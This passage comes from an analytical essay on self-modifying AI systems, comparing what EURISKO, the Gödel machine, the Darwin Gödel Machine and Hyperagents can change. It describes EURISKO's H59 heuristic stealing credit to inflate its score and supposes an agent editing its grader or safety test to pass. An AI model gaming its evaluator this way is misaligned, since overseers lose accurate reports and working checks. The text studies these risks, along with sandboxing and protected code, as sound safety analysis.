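| Hyperagents with the editing procedure frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about the same gain as the original system's, so the editable procedure brought no clear advantage in coding.

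Some improvements carried over to another subject. Hyperagents from the first two tasks produced much better graders for Olympiad mathematics within 50 rounds, while the original editing procedure made almost no progress. The hyperagents had added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet show improvement that accelerates or has no limit.

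### What can change and what stays fixed

The artefacts in the table below are concepts for AM, fleets for EURISKO, outputs for the Gödel machine, and agents for the last two systems.

| System | Search rules (T) | Value rules (E) | Acceptability rules (R) | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Lisp and all the heuristics |
| EURISKO | Can change | Can change, except for code Lenat later protected | Fixed by the tournament | Lisp, the tournament rules, the protected code |
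| Gödel machine | Can change after a proof | Can change after a proof | Can change after a proof | The hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code can change; the choice of parent can't | Fixed benchmark | Fixed; an agent must run and be able to edit code | The model, the archive procedure, the benchmark, the sandbox |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | As above, plus the procedure that plans the edits | Fixed evaluation | Fixed | The model, the choice of parent, the evaluation, the sandbox |

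Any bound that survives the changes has to come from the last column, but not every entry there provides one. Lisp and Python exclude almost nothing. The frozen language model makes forecasts easier, because its abilities limit what the agents can do well, but it gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The benchmark affects which agents are used to produce new ones, but each agent runs before it is scored.

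The sandbox does provide an informative bound. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with limited network access and a strict time limit. If the isolation works, no rewrite can change a file on the host computer or run past the limit. The team suggests that later systems might rewrite the script that trains the language model. That would make forecasts much less reliable, but a sandbox that the new model couldn't escape would provide the same bound.

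EURISKO had no such separation from the Lisp system it ran in. While experimenting with Lisp functions, it overwrote data belonging to Lisp's basic symbols and damaged its own environment. Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once the program could do it.

### When the evaluator is editable too

In one run of EURISKO, a new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why, and monitored it closely. Whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, taking credit for work it hadn't done. The heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

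If an agent can edit the program that grades it, a higher score no longer guarantees a better agent. An agent that solves 30 of 60 problems could change one line of the grader so that it reports 60 out of 60. The system would then tend to choose this agent as a parent, and its descendants would inherit the false score.

Any bound that depended on the evaluator also disappears once an agent can edit the evaluator. If an archive accepts only agents that pass a file-deletion test, an agent that can edit the test may enter the archive even though it would have failed the original version. A sandbox outside the agent's control still limits what the agent can do.

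The Gödel machine's proof requirement gives some protection, because the machine uses its current utility function to evaluate any proposed change to that function. The protection depends on what the function measures. If it counts problems solved in the outside world, a false entry in the machine's records doesn't increase utility. If it only reads a number in memory, the machine can easily prove that a larger number would increase utility, and it would have a reason to overwrite the number.

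Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle also be able to change how it is evaluated. They went only part of the way, running preliminary tests in which the system could edit how parents are chosen. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended such systems become, the harder it is to ensure that they keep improving and don't degenerate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. This part would resemble Lenat's protected code. They warn that even then, problems may grow from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out a desired property such as safety.

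### Whether these systems are transformational

Boden found that most AI models had no representation of their own rules. EURISKO's heuristics, however, can read and edit one another, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can read and edit their own code. Both systems are transformational by Boden's criterion, which is that a system can change its own rules.

By Wiggins's account, systems that rewrite their own code or heuristics are exploratory at the meta-level. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches among agents using a procedure that stays fixed for all 80 rounds. It changes only T, the rules for searching the space, since the conditions for joining the archive are fixed. EURISKO likewise improved how it designed fleets without changing which fleets were legal. Hyperagents can edit more of their own search, but the loop that chooses parents, tests children and stores them is still fixed.

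Under Boden's test, an idea is radically novel only if the earlier rules could not have produced it. This is a stricter standard than her remark about maps. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could already run commands and write any Python file, so in principle it could have written the best evolved agent directly, although the chance was tiny. The test is harder to apply to EURISKO's heuristics, because the result depends on whether "the earlier rules" means its original heuristics or everything that Lisp can express.
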